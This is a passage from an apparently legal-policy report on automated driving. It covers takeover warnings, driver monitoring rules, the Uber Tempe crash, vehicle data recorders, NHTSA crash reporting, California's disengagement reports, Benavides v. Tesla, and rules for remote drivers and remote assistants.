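The law could set a flexible period, protecting the driver for as long as a reasonable person would need to take over in the circumstances. Developers would then have to allow more time for a handover in heavy traffic than for one on an empty road. This fits the evidence on takeover times better than a fixed number does. But neither the driver nor the developer would know in advance when responsibility passes to the driver, which would make the certainty Widen and Koopman want from a statute harder to achieve.

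The British Act uses a third arrangement, in which the protection lasts until the warning ends or the driver takes over, whichever comes first. A company that chose a 15-second warning over a 10-second one would be responsible for the driving for up to five seconds longer. If its car drives well, those seconds add little risk of liability, but a company with doubts about its system has a reason to ask for the shortest period the government will accept. The length of the warning therefore depends heavily on how strictly officials judge what is "long enough".

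Liang and colleagues found that takeover results improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need, but worsen when the warning is unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a margin. A law with a fixed minimum allows this approach, but it doesn't reward a developer for predicting well above the minimum.

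A protected period could also lead developers to make the car request a takeover too early. If responsibility shifts 10 seconds after any request, a developer could make the car issue one at the slightest doubt, so that the period has already run out by the time anything goes wrong. Regulation 157 discourages this because the car can't withdraw a request, which ends only when the driver switches the system off or the car begins to stop. Every needless request would therefore interrupt a driver who is watching a film, and customers who paid for the feature would soon notice.

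Nobody has tested these predictions on the road, and the cars that could have provided evidence in Germany are largely gone because Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped their Level 3 systems. The effect of liability would also be hard to isolate. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, so a manufacturer has good reason to build one warning for all of them. If the same car gave a 10-second warning in both Germany and Britain, where drivers have very different protection, the approval rule would explain the timing better than either country's definition of who is driving.

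## How did the law shape the monitoring of drivers?

A German driver using a Level 3 system may look away from the road until the car requests a takeover. She may not look away when using driver assistance, because she is still the driver and ordinary traffic rules apply to her. In Arizona, for example, drivers must take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and may not watch television, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If the car is steering and braking, its driver can only take due care by watching the road and being ready to take over.

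These duties apply to the driver and don't require the manufacturer to check that she is watching or to warn her when she stops. Any such requirement has to come from elsewhere, such as a vehicle standard, a testing permit or a recall. Checks and warnings matter because people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. The NTSB cites research that found people detect failures less reliably when a system rarely fails.

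### Hands and eyes

Carmakers monitor drivers mainly through the steering wheel or a camera. A torque sensor measures the slight twisting force of a hand on the wheel. It doesn't track where the driver is looking, so someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel passes the check. Someone who hangs a weight on the wheel might pass too. The sensor can also trigger a warning when an attentive driver's grip is too light. A capacitive sensor, which detects touch, avoids that false alarm but still can't detect that the driver is looking at a phone.

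A cabin camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, so it can detect when the driver is reading a phone. But sunglasses or glare can hide the eyes, and the software may classify a careful look to the side as distraction. No camera can detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, states that current monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

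When the sensors detect a problem, the car usually shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and may finally slow down and stop. If the driver ignores the warnings, some systems also lock her out for the rest of the trip or longer. The threat of a lockout gives her a reason to keep watching the road, rather than looking up only when warned.

### Rules for test drivers

Nevada's 2012 rule required two people to monitor each test car unless the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles approved another arrangement. The duty to monitor fell on those two people, not on the company. The rule relied on people instead of sensors, but a second person can notice when the first stops watching.

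California's 2026 rules require only one test driver. The state's DMV defines a test driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The driver must know the technology's limits. The company's training must cover defensive driving and recovery from hazardous situations, and must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system.

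The sections on test drivers prohibit the manufacturer from testing unless the driver has situational awareness or is actively monitoring the car. A test driver who watches a film could therefore put the company in breach of its own duties. This gives the company a reason to check on her, although the sections do not require a second person or a camera.

### UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to cars that customers drive. It keeps the driver responsible throughout, even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself. UNECE reasons that because the driver must stay engaged, the car needs a way to check that she is, so the rule requires manufacturers to build one in.

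The car must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, warn a driver who seems disengaged, and stop if she doesn't respond. It may not start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, during the warning. The manufacturer must also guard against foreseeable misuse. The car must have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off.

According to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, the regulation originally required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and required alarms if they looked away from the road for five seconds. Amendments have since relaxed the rule on hands. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted further amendments in June 2026. A separate proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like"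 roads.

In January 2026 Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring, but warned that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety deficiencies, which didn't address China's request. The driver now has less to do but is still responsible for all of the driving, so everyone's safety depends more on the camera.

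### Recalls in the United States

The United States has no similar rule for driver monitoring and has relied on recalls. NHTSA can act when a product has a safety defect, but by then the cars are usually on the road. The NTSB investigates crashes but can only make recommendations. After a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the board asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

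In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering on roads other than highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed the underlying investigation in April 2024. In 211 of the 467 crashes it had analysed in detail, a Tesla hit something ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's later investigations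 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving option, opened in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and in October 2025 over traffic violations, are mainly about how the software drives.

Although Tesla's drivers were legally responsible for watching the road, NHTSA still treated weak driver monitoring as a possible defect. The driver's legal role therefore doesn't excuse the manufacturer from designing for people who stop watching. But a recall applies to only one company's product, and it comes only after the company has sold a system that the regulator finds inadequate.

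### Do reminders keep drivers attentive?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of safeguards in partially automated driving systems in March 2024. It wanted systems to monitor drivers' eyes and hands, escalate warnings quickly and lock out drivers who ignored them. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

In research released in September 2024, IIHS also studied how 14 people new to Autopilot responded to its attention warnings. Each drove a Tesla for about a month. Together they covered about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and escalated warnings became much rarer after the first week.

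In a second study, 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. They were more likely to do other things, such as check their phones, when its driver assistance was on than when they drove unaided. IIHS concluded that drivers in both studies had adapted their behaviour so that they could do distracting activities.

The Tesla drivers learned to respond to reminders, but a driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road. The samples were small, and the Tesla study had no group driving without reminders, so it can't show how much the reminders improved attention.

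### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

Uber had fitted a tablet over the Volvo's own screen, which showed the route and let the driver label unusual events. Uber's procedures required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Until autumn 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat had labelled events on a laptop. Uber then gave this job to the driver as well, saying that the tablet had simplified the labelling and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.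 Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

Nevada's 2012 rule would have required Uber to keep the second person or get approval for the change, but Arizona required neither. An Arizona executive order issued 17 days before the crash made companies that tested empty cars submit a written statement about compliance and safe stopping. Uber had a person aboard, so it was exempt and submitted nothing. The order didn't require anyone to check that the person was watching.

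Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. A track test by Thatcham Research in Britain found that a standard Volvo could avoid a dummy or slow significantly before hitting it.

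The car's data and cabin video show how the last seconds went:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision |
| 1.5 s | It detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
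| 1.2 s | It recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified Herzberg it discarded her previous positions. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the pause, the car still wouldn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash completely. When the alert sounded, the car was about 3.6 metres from Herzberg.

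A cabin camera recorded Vasquez throughout, but it couldn't warn her. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked video of Vasquez.

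### The findings and the prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

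The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Braking tests suggested that the operator could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend.

Uber suspended testing everywhere after the crash, and Arizona's governor barred it from resuming in the state. When Uber restarted testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, resolving a technical conflict that it had left unresolved while testing on public roads before the crash.

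Uber faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before, so it passed the case to a prosecutor in another county. Her letter, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. It also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.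 But the NTSB found that her account had streamed a show for the whole trip and that she had been looking towards her personal phone.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control takes the blame. Vasquez could have braked, and looking at either phone was a choice. But she had no say in Uber's decisions to remove the second employee and switch off the Volvo's automatic braking.

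### A safety device or evidence against the driver?

The best argument for monitoring is that it can interrupt distraction before it causes a crash. At Tempe, an alarm set to sound after five seconds of looking away would have sounded about one second before impact, roughly when Vasquez looked up anyway. A three-second alarm would have given her about three seconds, which might have been enough. It would have been better still to respond to her 26.5-second glance, more than 23 minutes before the crash. A live system could have warned her then and alerted a supervisor, who could have ended the trip.

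The opposing argument is that monitoring produces evidence against the driver without changing the product. Uber's camera gave investigators a detailed record of where Vasquez looked, but it didn't protect Herzberg. In a customer's car, a record of ignored warnings can similarly help the manufacturer argue that the driver was at fault.

Juries may be receptive to that. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reports experiments in which people eligible for jury service placed most of the fault on a human who had just received control from a machine, even when that person was probably too disadvantaged to meet any reasonable standard of care. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Teaching people about such handovers may partly correct the bias. These experiments only partly match the Tempe case, since Vasquez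 was supposed to be watching all along.

But the recordings can also count against the company. Uber's unreviewed video supported the NTSB's finding that the company had the means to supervise its operators but rarely used them. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil damages cases, but that rule doesn't cover a company's own video. A manufacturer that receives live reports of an inattentive driver and does nothing may be in a worse position than one that never collected such reports, because it can't claim ignorance. That risk could lead a company to intervene, or to avoid collecting the reports.

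How a car responds to inattention is better evidence of the company's motives than whether it has a camera. Recording an inattentive driver costs little and may help the company in court, whereas locking her out of the driving system annoys a customer. A law that only makes the driver responsible therefore gives the company more reason to record her than to lock her out. Regulation 171 limits the company's choice by requiring the car to stop if the driver ignores its warnings, though a driver who nudges the wheel after each warning may never trigger the stop.

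## What do vehicles record about who was in control, and whom do the records serve?

If responsibility for driving passes between a person and a machine during a trip, someone has to prove which of them had control at the time of a crash. The driver may claim that the system was steering, and the manufacturer may reply that she had switched it off. The moped rider hit by the car has no way of knowing who is right. The cabin light that the early American laws required shows when the system is on, but it leaves no record. Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash, but engineers developed it for cars that only people drove.

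### Thirty seconds of sensor data

In 2012, California passed a requirement that self-driving cars record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only, stay in the recorder until somebody downloads it, and be kept for three years. Nevada required the same recorder that year in nearly identical words, and its DMV required it in test cars as well as in cars for sale. California's statute, in LegalFix's *CA Veh Code § 38750* (2019), also requires manufacturers to tell buyers in writing what information the self-driving technology collects.

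Sensor data can show how a crash happened. If the camera images show a red light and a car that never slowed down, the moped rider doesn't need the driver's testimony. But neither text requires the car to store whether the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over or whether she touched the brake, so a recorder could comply with the law and still not show whether she or the system was driving.

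The two texts don't give anyone a right to read the data either. They require only that an external device can download it, and the manufacturer may be the only one with a suitable device. An injured person would normally have to sue and then ask the court to order disclosure. Both states generally allow two years to bring an injury claim, so the data should still exist when the case begins.

### Germany's log of handovers

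In 2017, the German parliament added the driver's right to look away to the Road Traffic Act, along with Section 63a, which requires the car to record whether the driver or the system is in control, rather than the car's surroundings. The car must store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault, according to the motoring club ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019).

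As parliament enacted it, the section requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. Authorities that punish traffic offences can request the data. The car's keeper must have it sent to anyone who needs it to bring or defend a claim over the crash. The Nevada and California texts don't include this right of access.

The log matters most to the driver, because German law presumes that she was at fault. If the log shows that the system was driving and never asked her to take over, it provides most of her defence. She may still lose if she ignored obvious circumstances, such as other drivers sounding their horns, which the log does not record. If the log shows that she did not respond to a takeover request 12 seconds before the crash, it helps the manufacturer instead. An injured person depends less on the log, because the vehicle's keeper is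 liable even without fault. According to Gleiss Lutz's *New legal rules automated driving*, parliament kept that rule and doubled the maximum compensation.

The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver. It also wanted the detailed rules on data protection and security to be issued together with the act. Two years after the act passed, ADAC said that nobody had yet settled where the data should be stored or how people entitled to it would get it. The driver could therefore end up depending on the manufacturer for the evidence she needs against it.

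### The United Nations log

UN Regulation 157, which sets the 10-second takeover sequence for motorway systems, requires a more detailed log. It records each time the system is switched on or off and the reason, such as the driver turning the wheel or pressing the off switch. It also records takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and a time in whole seconds. The log has to be readable through a standard port, but under the regulation, national law determines who may demand the data and how long it must remain available. Once the memory is full, new entries can overwrite the oldest.

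In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, Doherty (2021), a co-chair of the UN group on recorders, listed the log's purposes as establishing the cause of a crash and identifying the status of both the system and the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party that supervises the group later agreed that the main aim was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, though it accepted that people could also use the data to decide liability. A log designed for safety monitoring can leave out things a court would want, such as what the driver could see when she took over.

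The UN forum's new regulation on automated driving systems has its own rules for the vehicle's data recorder. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on which data that recorder should store for safety monitoring and incident investigation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Sweden has since asked whether the drafters plan to align the recorder in Regulation 157 with the new one.

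| Recorder | What it stores | How long | Who can read it | Whom it tends to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada and California, 2012 | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years | Whoever has a suitable device; no right of access in the text | Depends on what the sensors show; may not settle who was driving |
| Germany, section 63a, as enacted | Time and position of handovers, takeover requests and faults | Six months, or three years after a crash | Traffic authorities, and parties to a claim through the keeper | The driver if there was no request; the manufacturer if she ignored one |
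| UN Regulation 157 | Mode changes with reasons, takeover requests, manoeuvres, failures, collisions | Depends on national law | Readable through a standard port; national law decides who may demand it | As in Germany, but with better evidence of why the system switched off |

### The federal crash-reporting order

The United States also has a reporting rule, which sends information to a regulator instead of storing it in the car. NHTSA first issued this rule, the Standing General Order, in June 2021, and the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency uses the reports to look for safety defects, not to decide who pays for a crash.

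The order covers both driver assistance at SAE Level 2 and automated driving systems, which it defines as Level 3 and above. It classes a prototype by what its developer intends it to become, so Uber's 2016 argument that its test cars were only driver assistance wouldn't work under the order. Manufacturers and "operators" that NHTSA has named must report. An operator is the entity operating a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system. Private owners don't have to report, so the woman who sends her empty car across town doesn't have to file anything with NHTSA, even though she is the car's operator under California's statute.

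A crash can be reportable if the system was engaged, or if an attempt to engage it failed, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies report less serious crashes involving those systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

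The previous version gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the 2025 changes significantly eased the reporting requirements. Companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* says that many companies drastically underreport and that NHTSA missed a chance to fix this.

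The number of crashes a company reports depends partly on what its cars record. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. A company without such data may hear of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. In the first figures NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, but it also collected far more data from them than most of its competitors did, so the figures can't show whether its system was more dangerous.

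The order therefore gives companies some incentive to know less about their cars' crashes. Companies must report what they learn, but they don't have to investigate further, and a carmaker that adds a data connection to its cars will have more crashes to report. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, all of which an injured person's lawyer would probably want.

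### A system that switches off one second before the crash

Suppose a car with conditional automation (SAE Level 3) is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped van. The system switches off one second before impact, when the car is about 28 metres away. At the moment of the crash the car is in manual mode, so a record of that moment alone would suggest that the driver was responsible. At least three different sequences could lead to this result:

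| What happened | What a log of handovers and requests shows | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The system requested a takeover 12 seconds before impact, and the driver grabbed the wheel only at the last second | A request, then a handover 11 seconds later | The manufacturer |
| The system made no request, and the driver looked up, saw the van and grabbed the wheel | A handover with no request | The driver |
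| The system failed and shut itself off without warning | A fault or handover with no request | The driver |

NHTSA would receive a report in all three cases if the crash was serious enough, because the system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. A system would have to switch off more than 30 seconds, or 833 metres at this speed, before the crash to avoid the order. The 30-second window prevents companies from leaving such crashes out of the federal figures, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

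The recorders required by Nevada and California are less reliable here. The two states' rules cover a collision that occurs "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode", and this car had left that mode a second earlier, so a manufacturer could argue that it didn't have to keep the data. The better reading is that legislators wanted to preserve the 30 seconds before the crash, and a car can't predict whether its system will still be on at impact. But a recorder built to the literal wording could discard the data when control is most in dispute.

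Even the UN log records time only in whole seconds, so an interval that appears as one second could have lasted anywhere from almost zero to almost two. The log must show which event came first, so it can establish that the system switched off before the collision, but not how long the driver had to take over. Even with almost two seconds, she probably had less time than drivers in the published takeover studies needed on average. If the recorded gap were two or three seconds, the rounding could determine whether she had as much time as those drivers needed.

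Companies' own records are much more detailed. Uber's data from the Tempe crash, for example, included event times to hundredths of a second. The most precise evidence about a handover therefore usually belongs to a company with an interest in the outcome.

In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. This timing doesn't show that Tesla designed the system to shift blame, because software that recognizes an obstacle too late may reach its limits at just that moment. Tesla's own safety statistics have also counted crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact. But a driver who got control back in the last second had too little time to respond, even if Autopilot was off at impact.

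The legal effect depends on how the law defines the operator as well as on what the record shows. If the system shut itself off, the company would still be the legal driver under the model act, whereas in Germany the log can only help the person show that she wasn't careless.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 California also required companies to report handovers that didn't end in a crash. Each company with a testing permit had to file a yearly list of its "disengagements", which the regulation defined as times when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The company also had to report the miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode. The state published the reports, and journalists used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

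The ranking was a poor measure of safety. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with equally good software. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 100 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 10 times. The second company's testing is more dangerous, but it reports 10,000 miles per disengagement against the first company's 1,000. The ranking also counted a mile on an empty suburban road the same as a mile in central San Francisco.

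Companies including Waymo and Cruise said publicly that people could learn little from disengagement figures about how their cars performed. Favarò and colleagues, who analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017, described the data as fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the rules. Philip Koopman warned that judging companies by disengagements gives them a reason to discourage test drivers from intervening. Companies had an obvious interest in dropping an unflattering measure, but Koopman's objection is sound, because a rule meant to reveal weak software could make test drivers slower to intervene.

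California's DMV dropped the reports in its 2026 rules, concluding that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described them as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The old definition was narrower and covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, although a cautious company might well have reported more.

The replacement is a report of each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that leads a test driver to take over. California DMV's adopted text defines this as a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the car that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including failures that only degrade its performance. Industry commenters had asked for this measure, arguing that disengagement reports could overwhelm regulators with routine events.

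The new rule removes most of the penalty for caution. A test driver who takes over near a school because the pavement looks crowded adds nothing to the company's count. But the rule also gives the company more discretion over what counts. If a car fails to recognize a pedestrian and the test driver brakes, the company could say that nothing malfunctioned because the software worked as designed. If the test driver in Tempe had braked in time, the old rule would have counted the event because safety required her to take over. Under the new rule, Uber could have argued that its software's inability to recognize jaywalkers was a gap in the design, not a malfunction.

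The California DMV has other sources of information. Its new rules add monthly or quarterly reporting of operational data, and the department can demand information about a particular incident. Those powers work best when it already knows something happened, and it may never learn of a near miss that nobody films.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

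The case shows why knowing which mode a car was in at impact may not be enough to decide who was responsible. Autopilot was steering, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Both sides could accept that McGee was the driver and still disagree about who should pay damages.

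The plaintiffs and Tesla also fought over the car's data. Within minutes of the crash, the Model S had sent Tesla a file that included video and data from the final seconds. When the plaintiffs asked for the file, Tesla said it couldn't find it. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then recovered the data from the car's computer, which helped show that Tesla had received the file. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not believed it had the data.

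None of the three recorder rules would have required Tesla to keep this file. Nevada and California exclude driver assistance, and the German and UN rules apply to systems that let the driver look away. Tesla chose to collect the data, and the family had to sue and hire an expert to get it. Without the expert, the jury might have heard mainly about the accelerator and the phone.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal, it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for misconduct. The compensation figures are Tesla's share of about $129 million. McGee had settled separately. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury even the name Autopilot showed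 Tesla's willingness to mislead people, and that whether to trust the company came up repeatedly. The missing data can't have helped Tesla on that point, but the verdict doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave it.

Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict. She refused in a ruling made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

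In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Their objection bears on whether a jury can fault a carmaker for leaving out a better interface. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

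The outcome matters for the developer's share of the losses, s, which in the invented camera example had to exceed 0.625 before the camera was worth installing:

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $242.6 million | 1.88 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $170.4 million | 1.32 |
| Compensation only | $42.6 million | 0.33 |
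| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing | 0 |

A single verdict is a bad guide to what a company will pay on average, since many cases settle and manufacturers win others. Still, a company that based its decision on this verdict would leave the camera out if it counted only the compensation, but would include it if it counted either version of the punitive award, even though the driver was the legal operator throughout.

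The verdict's effect on recording is less certain. A company might hand over crash data promptly, because a jury may punish it for seeming to hide the data. Or it might collect less, because it can't be accused of hiding data it never had. Neither Florida's law on self-driving cars nor the federal order prevents companies from collecting less data on driver assistance. The federal order requires companies to report crashes they learn about, but doesn't require their cars to record them.

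## What changes when the person in control is not in the car?

A car with nobody aboard has no driver to warn, monitor or hand control back to. When it meets something it can't handle, it can stop or contact a person at a remote console. The console determines what that person can do to the car, and regulators have begun to write separate rules for different kinds of console.

### Two consoles

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi would have to cross the centre line to get past. With a remote-driving console, a person drives the car around the van with a wheel and pedals or a joystick. With a remote-assistance console, the car sends a question, such as whether the van is parked or only waiting. The person answers or suggests a path, and the car steers and brakes itself.

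A remote driver needs continuous video that is good enough to judge distances. A remote assistant, who suggests actions to the car, can often manage with less because the car still detects cyclists with its own sensors while it carries out the suggestion. If the connection drops, the assisted car can wait or pull over, but a remotely driven car is left moving without a driver unless its software can take over.

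Delay also matters more to a remote driver, because the video she sees is already out of date and her commands take time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry into seven companies by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The inquiry found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

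Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility, a Michigan company that runs driverless vehicles, told the senator's office that its worst case was 500. Neither company uses these links for ordinary driving, but the figures show what a remote driver would face. If the delay is the same in both directions, this is how far a car travels between filming something and receiving a command based on that image:

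| Delay in both directions together | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms (Waymo, American centres) | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 500 ms (Waymo, centres abroad) | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 1,000 ms (May Mobility, worst case) | 0.9 m | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |

The person's own reaction time comes on top of this, so remote driving is much easier to defend at walking pace than in traffic.

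Staffing also differs between the consoles. A remote driver can handle only one moving car at a time and needs practice driving from a screen, while an assistant can serve many cars in turn but has to know the traffic rules and understand the software's requests.

### How California split the remote operator

California's first rules for driverless testing, in 2018, had a single remote role. The California DMV defined a "remote operator" as a licensed person outside the driver's seat who engages and monitors the car and can talk to anyone inside. The definition allowed but did not require the ability to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop, so it covered both someone with a steering wheel and someone with only a status screen and a microphone. It was also consistent with the state's statute, which makes whoever engages an empty car its operator.

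The 2026 rules replaced this role with the remote driver and the remote assistant. The assistant may advise the car and alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, but may not drive it.

The California DMV says companies objected to its 2025 draft because the requirements for both roles didn't match industry standards. It then rewrote both definitions to align with SAE's 2021 taxonomy. In explaining these two changes, the DMV mentions neither crashes nor liability.

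The duties in California DMV's testing rules are considerably heavier for remote drivers:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The company names each driver to the state, which issues a personal permit | No personal permit |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | Limits on past violations, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
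| Training | Certified for each remote driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Staffing | The company describes how it assigns drivers and reduces fatigue | The company describes how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs |
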